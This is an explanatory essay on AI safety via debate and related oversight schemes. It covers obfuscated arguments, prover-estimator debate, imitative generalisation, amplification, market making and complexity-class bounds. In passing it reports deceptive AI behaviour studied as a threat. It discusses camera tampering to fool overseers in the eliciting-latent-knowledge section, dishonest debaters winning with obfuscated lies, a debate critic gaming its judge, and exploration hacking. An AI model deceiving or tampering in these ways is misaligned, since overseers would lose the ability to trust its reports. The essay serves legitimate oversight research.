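Suppose a parliament is considering a draft law with 1,000 clauses, and Alice claims that none of them conflicts with any of the country's 1,000 statutes. A lawyer asked on the spot whether clause 412 conflicts with any statute doesn't know, so *O* returns ⊥. An AI system that has learned all the statutes may know straight away, so *D* returns "no".

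The model makes two assumptions about every query *q*:

- If *D*(*q*) = ⊥, then *O*(*q*) = ⊥. In other words, the debaters know everything that people know.
- There is a program *Sim* that consults only *O* and gives the same answers as *D*, so that *Sim*ᴼ(*q*) = *D*(*q*). It takes on the order of *c*(|*q*|) steps, where |*q*| is the length of the query.

The *cost function* *c* measures how much human-judgeable work can replace one answer from *D*. For clause 412, *Sim* could ask the lawyer about one statute at a time, which takes 1,000 questions. According to the post, if *D* is much more powerful than *O* and nothing connects them, there is no hope of doing anything useful with *O* alone.

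The second assumption makes this a model of limited computation. If people would give the same answers to every question in two possible worlds, *Sim* has the same output in both, and so does *D*. A judge with unlimited time could therefore learn anything from people that it could learn from *D*. The model does not cover Judge B's hidden list, which the people behind *O* have not seen either.

### The argument from the Church–Turing thesis

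The post's reason to expect that *Sim* exists is the *extended Church–Turing thesis*, the claim that a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slow-down. Human judgment is a computation, and so is whatever an AI system does. If an AI system reaches an answer in *t* steps, there should therefore be a version in human-judgeable steps whose length is at most polynomial in *t*. Anyone who accepts the thesis cannot object that some AI reasoning has no such version.

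The post acknowledges that the human version may still be far too long. If the polynomial is *t*¹⁰⁰, ten steps by the AI system become 10¹⁰⁰ human steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even *t*² turns a million steps into a trillion. The post suggests that training could create such a gap by condensing a huge dataset into fast rules of thumb, while the human version might be as long as the dataset. If the dataset contained ten trillion words, reading it at 250 words a minute would take about 76,000 years.

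The most direct human version is the network's own arithmetic, written out one multiplication at a time. A person could check every line, but this would show only that the network answers "no conflict", not that there is no conflict. The two-oracle model does not separate these, because it treats *D*'s answers as knowledge. In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues raised the possibility that powerful AI systems will perform polynomial-time computations that have no human-verifiable transcript of polynomial length. That remains possible under the Church–Turing thesis if "verifiable" means that a person can see why the answer is right.

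### 2,000 steps instead of a million

Comparing every clause of the draft law with every statute takes a million comparisons. In the doubly-efficient protocol with cross-examination, Alice would have to write them all out. The two-oracle model suggests a shorter debate:

1. Alice writes down *D*'s answer for each of the 1,000 clauses.
2. Bob names a clause that he says she got wrong, such as clause 412.
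3. Alice compares clause 412 with each of the 1,000 statutes and writes down the results.
4. Bob names a statute that he says does conflict with the clause.
5. A lawyer compares the clause with that statute, and the result decides the debate.

Alice writes out 2,000 steps, and the lawyer answers one question. The post extends this to a series of oracles with human judgment at the bottom. A program can reproduce each oracle's answers by consulting the next weaker one. If every answer expands into 1,000 steps at the level below, each new level adds 1,000 steps to the debate but multiplies the length of the full version by 1,000.

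| Levels | Steps Alice writes out | Steps in the full human version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1 million |
| 3 | 3,000 | 1 billion |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10³⁰ |

These savings require Bob to know, at every level, which of Alice's answers is wrong, but a dishonest Alice can sometimes build an argument in which neither of them knows which answer is wrong.

### Knowledge that comes from data

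Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* starts from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something: reasoning step by step about what follows from what, as in logic or computation, and learning from data and generalising. Debate checks step-by-step reasoning, such as comparing a clause with a statute.

A doctor who has seen 10,000 rashes may recognise a disease at a glance and be right to feel 90 percent sure, but be unable to write, in any reasonable time, an argument for her diagnosis that a layperson could check line by line. Barnes and Christiano think this is much more common among experts than being able to produce such an argument. Experts often trust their concepts because of long experience rather than because they derived them from simpler principles.

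*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives an example of a machine with this kind of knowledge. In a hypothetical world that has invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics, scientists train a network on a few hundred days of observations of the planets. The network then accurately predicts the planets' positions many days ahead, but the scientists still have no theory of why the planets move as they do.

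A debate could include the observations themselves, but for a modern AI system this might mean attaching an argument as long as the training data whenever learned knowledge came up. In *Learning the prior*, Christiano (2020) proposes that people instead judge a readable summary of what can be learned from the data. Barnes calls this method *imitative generalisation* and, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains it using photographs of dogs.

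Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photos is standing on snow, but some huskies in a new, unlabelled set are on grass. Two hypotheses fit the labelled photos equally well. One is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. The other is that a photo shows a husky if the bottom half contains many white pixels. An ordinary network might learn the rule about white pixels, and would then fail to recognise huskies on grass. People find the first hypothesis far more plausible, even if they have never heard of huskies.

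Let *Z* be a hypothesis in a form that people can use, and let *y*ᵢ be the correct label for photo *x*ᵢ. The method looks for the *Z* with the highest score, where the score is

log P(*Z*) + Σᵢ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *Z*)

The first term, the *prior*, is how plausible people find *Z* before they see the data. The sum, the *likelihood*, measures how well people who assumed *Z* would predict the known labels. *Notes on learning the prior* derives this score from Bayes' theorem. If the examples are independent, the highest-scoring *Z* is the hypothesis a person would consider most probable after studying all the data.

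The full procedure has four steps:

1. People rate the plausibility of some hypotheses. They also estimate, for some photos, how likely each label is if a given hypothesis is true. Networks learn to imitate both kinds of judgment.
2. A computer uses these networks to search for the *Z* with the highest score on the labelled photos.
3. People use the winning *Z* to label a random sample of the new photos.
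4. Another network learns to imitate those labels and applies them to the rest of the new photos.

Suppose there are 1,000 labelled photos and both husky hypotheses give each correct label a probability of 0.9. If people find the wolf-like dog 1,000 times more plausible before seeing the photos, it stays 1,000 times more probable afterwards. But a hypothesis that they find a million times less plausible than its rival will become the more probable one if it gives each correct label a probability of 0.918, because that is 2 percent higher and 1.02¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 400 million. People who had never heard of gravity might likewise find it absurd that the Sun pulls on the planets through empty space, but accept it because it predicts so well.

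The computer does the part that would take a person too long, and people need to consider only one photo at a time. A person with enough time could have found the same *Z* alone, so in that respect the method turns a problem of missing knowledge into one of limited computation.

The human prior only partly replaces the missing knowledge. The labelled photos look the same whether "husky" means the dog or the snow, so by the strict definition anyone who has only those photos is missing information. The prior gives people a sensible guess about which meaning is right. The theorems about debate guarantee the right verdict in every world the model allows, whereas a prior can guarantee it only in the worlds that people expected.

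The last network may also fail in ways that the sample does not reveal. A commenter on Christiano's post imagined a network that learns from *N* human answers and then answers 10*N* more questions, with a 1/(10*N*) chance of giving a catastrophic answer to each question. It would have about a 90 percent chance of giving no catastrophic answers in the first *N*, and about a 63 percent chance of giving at least one in the next 10*N*. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees good answers only on average and must be combined with other methods to guard against rare failures.

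### Rating a whole theory

A person needs only the part of *Z* about similar dogs to label one photo, but people rating *Z* have to estimate the probability that all of it is true. Christiano imagines that *Z* could be as large as a library for an AI system that has learned from billions of examples.

*Notes on learning the prior* shows how much this estimate depends on how the statements are related. If *Z* contains 1,000 independent statements, each 99 percent likely, the chance that all are true is about 1 in 23,000. If they all restate the same fact, the chance is 99 percent. A single statement that is certainly false reduces the probability of *Z* to zero.

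It can be hard to tell which statements are independent. Irving's *Learning the smooth prior* lists several ways of saying that a husky resembles a wolf, and then the statement that tomatoes are usually red. If each statement has a probability of 0.9, all the husky statements together still have a probability of about 0.9, and adding the tomato statement lowers it to about 0.8. But a network can generate a long series of statements that changes gradually from huskies to tomatoes. Only neighbouring statements are closely connected, so the series has no natural dividing points between independent groups.

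Rohin Shah, in a discussion with Irving, suggested settling the probability of *Z* by repeatedly splitting *Z* in half. Alice says that *Z* has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the product of 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. Bob accepts the first figure but says the second should be 10⁻¹¹. They then split the disputed half in the same way, and continue until they disagree about one sentence.

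When Judge A reaches a single entry, A can read it and ignore the others, but here the person has to say how likely one sentence is given all the others, which may fill a library. Shah replied that the debaters could then argue about whether anything else in *Z* matters to that sentence. Irving thought this assumes people can reconstruct the probability of the whole from judgments about one or two statements at a time.

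The *Notes* use a four-sided die to show that such an assumption cannot be exactly true. In a slightly stronger version of that example, someone rolls the die out of sight, and *Z* consists of three statements:

- The number is 1 or 2.
- The number is 1 or 3.
- The number is 2 or 3.

Each statement has a probability of 1/2, and any two of them are both true with probability 1/4, but all three cannot be true. Changing the last statement to "The number is 1 or 4" leaves the probabilities for single statements and pairs the same, but now all three are true if the number is 1, which has a probability of 1/4. A judge who considers at most two statements at a time therefore cannot tell an impossible theory from a possible one. The contradiction is easy to see among three short statements, but similar examples exist with any number of statements.

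Irving hopes that an approximate version of the assumption will be enough. Computers round numbers, but for some calculations mathematicians can prove that the rounding errors stay small no matter what inputs an adversary chooses. Nobody has yet found a comparable bound on the errors in human judgments about large theories.

*Z* could also be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 detects dog ears". People would then not have to describe in words everything the network detects. A note calling the network's snow detector a "husky detector" would fit the labelled photos just as well, so people would have to reject it by examining how the network works. They might notice, for example, that the detector does not respond to ears, tail or coat. Barnes considers this step both difficult and important. It is not clear what notes would let a person use all the information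 in a large network, or judge how plausible the annotated network is.

### Experiments as queries

A judge that can run experiments can learn some things without a theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let their oracle return "responses from nature" as well as human answers, so a query can describe an experimental procedure and the answer can report the result.

Suppose Alice argues that a new alloy is safe for aircraft by predicting the results of 1,000 laboratory tests. Bob says the alloy would fail test 630. The laboratory runs only that test, and the result settles the debate. Neither debater could fake this result, just as neither could fake the one genuine pixel in the game with the cat.

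The doubly-efficient theorem gives the honest debater access to the same oracle as the judge. In practice, the debater must be able to predict what people would say if the oracle stands for human judgment, or how tests would turn out if it stands for experiments. If the AI systems can't predict the test results, an honest Bob cannot tell which of Alice's 1,000 predictions to challenge. He would have to run the tests himself, and the debate would save no laboratory work.

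The model also counts every query as one step, whether a lawyer reads a sentence or a hospital runs a ten-year trial. A query whose result depends on chance takes even more work, because the judge has to repeat it when it is disputed. Suppose the query is to give one student caffeine and another a placebo for six weeks, and report whether the first scores higher in the final exam. If *K*, the plan's sensitivity to changes in the oracle's answers, is 1, one challenge takes about 20 million repetitions with the published constants, and therefore 40 million students.

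Each repetition must also be an independent draw under the same conditions. If a government repeatedly announced a false bank failure to measure how often depositors panic, people would remember the earlier announcements, so the trials would not be independent. Researchers also cannot repeat a test of a plan to cool the Earth under the same conditions, because there is only one Earth. They can replace such experiments with simulations or small trials, but the theorem then guarantees agreement only with the substitute.

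Instruments can mislead the judge as well. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider an AI system that predicts what cameras will show and a planner that picks actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The prediction model may contain information about the tampering that doesn't appear on the screen.

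If the oracle consists of those cameras, its answers are the same in the good world and the bad one, and the judge is as badly off as Judge B. A debater who truthfully reported the tampering would lose, as would one who contradicted the clerk's misreading of entry 17. Sending someone to look would help only if the AI system cannot also control what that person sees.

### Facts that leave no trace

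The judge can recover a fact by computation only if the question, the data, the human answers or the experimental results contain some trace of it.

Suppose an AI system's training data included a web page that gave the year a village theatre closed. If the developer kept the data, a long search will find the page, so the judge is limited only by computation. If the developer deleted the data and the page has gone offline, the last trace may be in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusted. A page that gave the year as 1962 would probably have led to slightly different weights from one that gave it as 1963. A judge with access to the weights might therefore still have the information, but would need a way to read it without relying on the network's answers.

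Even a perfect reading of the weights would reveal only what was written on the page. If the page was wrong and no other evidence survives, neither computation nor experiment will give the right year.

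## Arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

In the debate over the draft law, Alice writes out 2,000 steps instead of a million because Bob can name the clause she got wrong. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both debaters know is wrong, although neither can find the mistake. Such an *obfuscated argument* has so few flawed steps among its many sound ones that checking steps at random is unlikely to reveal them.

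### A number with two secret factors

A computer can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. By Fermat's little theorem, if 1591 were prime, dividing 2¹⁵⁹⁰ by 1591 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 471, so 1591 is not prime. This does not reveal the factors, 37 and 43. The Miller–Rabin test refines the idea and runs in polynomial time, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for factoring.

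Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number *N* that is the product of two secret primes. Suppose Alice claims that *N* is prime.

1. If *N* is not prime, it has a factor no larger than its square root, which is about 10³⁰⁸. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into 1,000 intervals and claims that none contains a factor.
2. Bob has run the test, so he knows that one interval does contain a factor. To know which one, he would have to make progress towards factoring *N*.
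3. He picks an interval at random. Alice divides it into 1,000 smaller ones and makes the same claim about each.
4. After about 103 rounds, one number is left. The judge divides *N* by it, almost certainly finds that it is not a factor, and rules for Alice.

Bob's chance of following the error to the end is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. Alice does not need to know the factors either, so lying takes her very little computation.

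*N* determines its own factors, so nobody in this debate is missing information, but the judge and both debaters have limited computation. In the 2018 theorem, Bob had unlimited computing power, so he would have picked the right interval every time.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this lie would succeed in practice, because an honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one in an interval proves little. They worry more about arguments that look just like honest ones.

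### Physics debates between people

There is a general recipe for obfuscation. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim *F*. She picks a statement that neither debater can settle, such as "the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi is even", and makes two claims:

- The digit is even.
- If the digit is even, then *F* is true.

Together these imply *F*, so exactly one of them is false, but Bob doesn't know which. Alice can split both claims in the same way with other unsettled statements, which leaves one false claim among four. After ten rounds of splitting, one claim among 1,024 is false, and Bob can only give each about a 0.1 percent chance of being false.

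In a real debate, a remark about pi would look suspicious. Barnes and Christiano therefore recommend that the liar use subclaims an honest debater might plausibly make. Each subclaim should probably be true if Alice's answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong.

Researchers discovered the problem by running debates between people on physics questions, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would be too hard for them to solve alone. As far as the researchers could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied.

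Honest arguments were long and delicate too. Two that the researchers had expanded less than halfway already contained about 30 claims each. The two debaters' probabilities for the final claims were never further apart than about 100 and 96 percent, and a judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater. These experiments show that people can build arguments whose flaw neither debater can find, but not how often those arguments would succeed. Barnes later said that the team had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws.

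Barnes and Christiano extended debate to NEXP by adding cross-examination, assuming debaters with unlimited computation. They later concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in *MA*, the class of problems whose solutions a polynomial-time judge can check using random choices. Debaters could then write out their whole arguments, and an AI system trained to imitate a human checker could read every line.

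### Answering "I don't know"

The two-oracle model, in which *D* represents what the debaters know, describes the failure more exactly. *D* returns ⊥ ("I don't know") when asked whether an interval contains a factor of *N*, but Alice still answers "no" for each of the 1,000 intervals. Bob can see that she is overstating what she knows, but the rules require him to pick a wrong step. If he has to check every answer to find one, recursion no longer saves any work.

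*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions. He chooses two primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain a factor of the product. If she again answers "no" for every interval, he can prove her wrong because he knows the factors. A problem like this, which its author can solve using secret information, is called a *trapdoor instance*.

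Bob must be able to generate such problems, and Alice must be unable to tell them from the ones in the debate. The first condition fails for some puzzles based on a *cryptographic hash function*, which turns any text into a short string that looks random. Suppose the puzzle gives a text *x* and asks for a second text *w* such that the hash of the two together is all zeros. Bob cannot plant a solution, because finding even one suitable pair is hard. If the puzzle's author can also choose the target string, Bob can plant a solution by picking *x* and *w*, computing their hash and announcing the result as the target.

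A commenter raised a simpler objection, which is that the fresh copy of Alice can truthfully say "I don't know", because she doesn't know Bob's secret factors. Under the proposed rules, Bob then has to go back to the original 1,000 intervals, no better off than before. One of the researchers replied that her ignorance would count against her only if the two problems were known to be similarly difficult, and that nobody had found a useful way to formalise this.

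### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid asking Bob to find the flaw. In *prover-estimator debate*, Alice, the prover, breaks down the claim and chooses where the debate goes next. Bob, the estimator, only states probabilities. A debate with *d* rounds works as follows, with *k* counting down from *d* to 1:

1. Alice answers the question. Bob states the probability *p* that the correct answer is yes, and a trusted random draw produces a yes with that probability. Alice receives a small reward, *r*^(*d*+1), if the draw matches her answer.
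2. Alice says whether *p* is too low (*a* = 1), too high (*a* = −1) or about right (*a* = 0). She then breaks the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob states a probability for each subclaim in turn, and a random draw marks it true or false accordingly. He may take the earlier draws into account.
4. A fixed rule works out whether the claim would be true (*z* = 1) or false (*z* = 0) if the draws were correct. Alice receives *r*^*k* · *a* · (*z* − *p*), and Bob loses the same amount.
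5. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round, and Bob's probability for it becomes the new *p*.
6. After the last round, a person judges whether the remaining claim is true. Alice again says in which direction Bob is wrong, and the person's verdict takes the place of *z*. The stake is now 1.

The number *r* is less than 1, so the stakes rise from round to round. If the final claim refers to evidence that Alice supplied, an isolated copy of her must provide that evidence, as in cross-examination.

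In the formal protocol, the human judge decides only one small claim, at the end. A less formal account in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) also has the judge decide in each round whether Bob's new probabilities are consistent with his previous one.

### Stable and unstable arguments

Bob could abuse his position by doubting everything a little. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require that small errors about the subclaims have limited effects on the conclusion. Their 2025 definition compares two sets of probabilities for the subclaims, *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ. An argument is *(ε, ρ)-stable* if, whenever |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ| < ε for every subclaim, whatever the earlier draws,

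|P(conclusion true, using *p*) − P(conclusion true, using *q*)| < ρε

with ρ below 1. Errors must therefore shrink as they pass up to the conclusion.

The July 2026 revision replaces this with *ρ-stability*. This requires that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors tend to occur together. The parameter ρ, which can be larger than 1, is the same measure of delicacy that Li and colleagues use. The corrected proof sets *r* = 1/ρ.

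For example, suppose ρ is 2 and *d* is 1, so the stakes are 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Alice claims that a drug lowers blood pressure. The fixed rule accepts this claim if at least six of ten trials showed a reduction, and all ten did. If Bob is honest, he gives probability 1 throughout, and Alice earns 1/4 from the first step and nothing later.

Suppose Bob says instead that the claim is certainly false. Alice loses the 1/4 and says that he is too low. For the ten draws to contain fewer than six reductions every time, Bob has to make at least five of the trials false. He can choose the five at random, which gives each trial a probability of 1/2. Alice names any trial, a person confirms that it found a reduction, and she earns 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. If Bob instead tells the truth about the trials, the draws contradict his first answer and Alice earns 1/2 at that point. Either way, Bob loses 1/4 more by lying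 than by being honest.

Suppose Alice offers a mathematical proof with ten steps, all of them correct. The conclusion fails if any step fails, so the smallest ρ for this argument is 10. Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong and that each step has a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong. Alice picks a step, a person confirms it, and she earns only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

| Alice's true argument | Alice's payoff if Bob is honest | Alice's payoff if Bob says she is wrong |
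|---|---|---|
| At least six of ten trials | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| All ten steps of a proof | 0.25 | 0.10 |

In the second row, Bob does better by lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem therefore guarantees Alice a good payoff for telling the truth only if her argument is stable.

Setting ρ to 10 would make honesty Bob's best choice again, but it would reduce Alice's payoff against an honest Bob to 1/ρ^(*d*+1), or 1/100. With five rounds, that payoff is 1/64 if ρ is 2 and 1/1,000,000 if ρ is 10. Training would then have to detect an extremely small reward for honesty.

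### How Bob can win without finding the flaw

Suppose one of the ten steps in Alice's proof really is wrong and neither debater knows which. An honest Bob gives each step a 90 percent chance of being correct, just as the lying Bob did. Alice says that is too low and picks a step. Nine times in ten she gains 0.1, and one time in ten she loses 0.9, so her average gain is zero. The same defence works when any of 1,000 intervals might contain a factor.

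Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob has such a defence against any fixed strategy of Alice's, including when her argument is unstable. Bob's probabilities do not have to match the truth. They only have to differ from it in ways that Alice is unable to detect. The proof starts with every combination of answers equally likely, looks for a test based on Alice's own strategy that separates these guesses from the truth, and adjusts the guesses to remove the difference. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test works. Alice's average payoff is then less than

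P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η

where η is an error that Bob can make smaller by computing more.

However, each adjustment uses the true answers, which may take exponential time to calculate. The theorem proves that a good Bob of limited size exists but doesn't give a feasible way to find him, so training would have to find him.

The resulting Bob can still be large. In the corrected proof, he makes on the order of *q* · 2^(3*q*) · *n* · *d*²/η² calls to Alice's strategy. With ten subclaims per round, 2^(3*q*) alone is about a billion, while a five-round debate has only 100,000 final claims, so writing them all out would take far less computation than the bound allows. The theorem is about much longer arguments in which *q* stays fixed. In the 2025 version, the full argument has about *n*^*c* steps and an honest Alice's expected reward is about 1/*n*. For η to be smaller than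 this reward, Bob needs on the order of *n*³ calls, ignoring the other factors, so the bound is lower than the number of steps in the full argument only if *c* is greater than 3.

Honest Alice must also know the answer to every subclaim she uses, a condition called *A-provability*. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can. If stability and A-provability each fail on at most 1 percent of questions, the corrected proof shows that Alice gives wrong answers on fewer than 5 percent of questions at any sufficiently close approximation to such an equilibrium. This guarantee is an average over questions, so it does not ensure the right verdict in every debate.

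The result covers limits on Bob's computation as well as the judge's, but not a flaw that Alice knows about and Bob does not. When a commenter asked about this case, Irving replied that both debaters in the model have the same heuristics, as if they were copies of one AI system. He expected that a stronger or very different Alice could steer the argument into places where Bob could not defend himself.

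### Where stable arguments come from

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to make an argument stable if every human judgment in it has enough independent supporting evidence. The debaters ask about each piece of evidence and take the majority answer, a technique John von Neumann proposed for building reliable machines from unreliable parts.

Voting is safe only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If all ten blood pressure trials used monitors with the same fault, Alice could defend "at least six of ten" perfectly and still be wrong about the drug. Neither counting more trials nor asking the oracle about each one would reveal the fault, because independence depends on how the evidence was produced. A judge who doesn't know where the monitors came from is missing information that the protocol cannot supply.

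Jacob Pfau, an alignment researcher, has proposed using questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem *Y* to prove theorem *X*?" to test how often stable arguments exist. The debaters, but not the judge, would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different but valid proof, so the honest debater would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use. Pfau is unsure what independent evidence would look like in this case.

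### Barnes's objection

Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim that their work mitigates obfuscated arguments because a dishonest Alice can no longer win by forcing Bob to solve an intractable problem. Barnes praised the formal work but argued that it should not change anyone's view much on whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that break questions down. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving agreed with her comment.

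Pfau asked why the new protocol was not a significant advance, given that dishonest arguments now lose. Barnes answered that making them lose had never been the difficulty, because a judge can reject every argument that might be obfuscated. But that judge would also reject honest arguments that are long and delicate. The challenge in 2020 was to tell these honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and she did not think the new protocol solved the original examples.

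The ten-step proof supports her. Bob can state the same probabilities whether or not the proof contains a flaw, and a person who checks one step will usually find it correct either way. Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020 that judges could trust an argument only if it would take many flaws to make it wrong. Prover-estimator debate turns that condition into a payoff rule backed by a proof, which is useful for training, but it doesn't cover honest arguments that a few flaws could make wrong.

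Barnes sees two remaining hopes. One is that obfuscation is rare in practice, perhaps because debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for anything they know. A possible exception is translation learned from separate texts in each language, with no translated examples. Barnes came to think that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. The other hope is a protocol that detects when the debaters *would* know which branch contained a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians can often tell this about a proposed lemma, but nobody can for intervals that might contain a prime factor.

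### A test with small language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover and estimator on questions about long passages. They used Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and larger commercial models judged the final claims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent with the smallest model, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate, the subclaims drifted from the original question and the estimator gave probabilities close to one half at every level.

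Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, not merely to scale. Their evidence that scale is not the whole explanation is weak. The smallest prover barely changed during training, and the 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations. They also trained the estimator directly on the judge's labels for subclaims, whereas the theorem relies on payoffs and needs only one human judgment per debate. They do not regard their result as a refutation, and they did not test obfuscated arguments.

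A Google DeepMind team that included Brown-Cohen had more success with a simpler game in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Alice solved a mathematical problem, Bob criticised the solution, and a language model judged. Training Alice alone against that judge gave a lower peak accuracy than training with the correct answers, and debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. But Bob tried to sway the judge with capital letters and claims of "catastrophic" flaws, and the team had to limit the length of his criticisms. The game had no estimator or recursion, so it does not test Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

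### Open problems

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* still lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things its case requires. The UK AI Security Institute has published ten subproblems for improving debate protocols. One is to reduce the factors in Bob's cost or prove that they are necessary. Another asks for a better definition of stability and for conditions under which a polynomial-time procedure could find Bob's strategy. The institute suspects that exponential time is needed in general. The other eight are to:

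- bring back counterarguments and cross-examination without bringing back obfuscation;
- let Alice be less accurate when she estimates where Bob is wrong;
- deal with steps that are bound to be unstable, such as interpreting the question, which the current theorems assume everybody gets right;
- find ways of stabilising arguments in ordinary language, like the error-correcting methods that stabilise computations;
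- reduce the extra computing power that Bob needs;
- prevent exploration hacking;
- let Bob block questions that exploit systematic human errors;
- find similar results for methods based on Bayesian reasoning.

The institute separately asks for a definition of honesty that is weaker than correctness. If Alice cannot work out the answer, the current theorems guarantee nothing about what she will say. One proposal is to call her honest if no small computation built from her own abilities can tell her correct arguments from her incorrect ones much better than chance. A debate could then aim for Alice's best guess on questions that she, Bob and the judge all lack the computation to answer correctly.

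## What the judge must already know at the last step of debate, amplification and market making

No matter how a debate breaks down its question, it ends with a leaf judgment, a small question that a person answers directly. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a computation as a tree with questions to people at its leaves. In the debate over the 1,024 numbers, the leaf question is whether entry 17 is 40. The judge needs almost no time to answer but must be able to read the entry. Amplification and market making also build answers to hard questions from small human judgments, but the questions people answer are different.

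### Amplification

In *amplification*, a person answers questions with help from an AI model, and the model learns to imitate the assisted person's answers.

1. A person, *H*, receives a question *q*.
2. *H* divides *q* into smaller questions, puts them to the model *M* and combines the answers.
3. Training adjusts *M* so that it gives *H*'s answer when asked *q*.
4. *H* answers further questions with the improved *M*.

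If training succeeds perfectly, then for every question

*M*(*q*) = *H*(*q*, *M*)

where *H*(*q*, *M*) is the answer *H* gives when free to consult *M*. The model then behaves like a person who can consult copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies. Christiano's name for this ideal is HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH".

In amplification, *H* has to know how to divide the question. Rohin Shah, discussing *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, distinguishes two versions of *factored cognition*, the assumption that people can handle hard questions in pieces. In the strong version, a person can answer any question either directly or by dividing it up and combining the answers to the parts. In the weak version, a good breakdown exists and a person can check every part of it, but might never have found it. Amplification needs the strong version, while debate needs only the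 weak one because the debaters find the breakdown.

### Market making

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposes training two models. *M* predicts what a person will end up believing, and an adversary, *Adv*, looks for arguments that will prove *M* wrong. For a yes-or-no question, the procedure is:

1. *M* predicts the probability that *H* will give to "yes" at the end, say 40 percent.
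2. *Adv* produces the argument that will move *H* furthest from that prediction.
3. *M* reads the argument and predicts again. These two steps repeat until the predictions stop changing.
4. *H* reads all the arguments and states a probability. Training rewards *M* for predicting it and *Adv* for the shifts it caused.
5. The developer keeps *M* and throws *Adv* away.

*M*'s predictions are like prices in a betting market, and *Adv* is like a trader who can influence the outcome. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if the answer is yes costs 40 cents. If a trader has an argument that would raise the chance of a yes to 80 percent, she can buy the ticket and double her money on average. If her argument would lower the chance to 10 percent, she can buy "no" tickets at 60 cents and make an average profit of 50 percent. A settled price therefore suggests that *Adv* can't find an argument that would move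 *H* further.

At the last step, *H* answers the original question with the arguments attached. *H* must be able to reach the right view by reading them, but doesn't have to divide the question. A commenter asked what would happen if *H* were an educated person in 1690 and the question were whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about this in the centuries since and are still confused about parts of it. After a fixed number of arguments, the person's view might mostly reflect what they believed at the start. Hubinger replied that training should continue until *H*'s view settles, but he could not say what a trained *M* would do with a question that takes longer to settle than any it was trained on.

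*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) adapts market making to groups of language models, which trade on a proposition as they add evidence and reasoning. The price reflects the models' collective belief, so a person no longer makes the final judgment.

### Hubinger's ranking

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger ranks these proposals by complexity class, assuming as before that *H* can solve any problem in P but nothing harder and that *M* is optimal. *H* can also consult *M* during training, and the proofs work only if each consultation counts as a single step. All the results are lower bounds, so a proposal might reach a higher complexity class than the table lists for it.

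| Class | Problems in the class | Proposals that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Solvable in polynomial time | Imitating a person who has no help |
| PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Solvable in exponential time | Amplification, market making |
| NEXP | Solutions checkable in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Solvable by a program that always finishes | Amplification and market making with pointers |

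The table includes a correction that Hubinger published six days after his original post of July 2020. He had first placed amplification without pointers, which he calls weak HCH, in PSPACE alongside debate, and only market making in EXP. A commenter then sketched a proof that amplification reaches EXP too. The correction also covers two relatives of amplification in which people score the model's answers instead of supplying their own.

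The proof imagines a machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps and uses up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cells of memory. In the PSPACE debate, Alice could write out the machine's whole state, but this machine's state is far too long. However, "What is in cell 40 after step *t*?" is a short question, because *t* has at most 302 digits. Let the answer also say whether the machine's reading head is over the cell and, if so, what internal state the machine is in. *H* then follows three rules:

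- If *t* is 0, read the answer off the original problem.
- Otherwise, ask *M* what was in cells 39, 40 and 41 after step *t* − 1. The head moves at most one cell per step, so these three answers and the machine's rules determine what is in cell 40 now.
- To learn the machine's verdict, ask *M* about cell 1 after step 2¹⁰⁰⁰. (Let the machine return to cell 1 when it has finished and stay there.)

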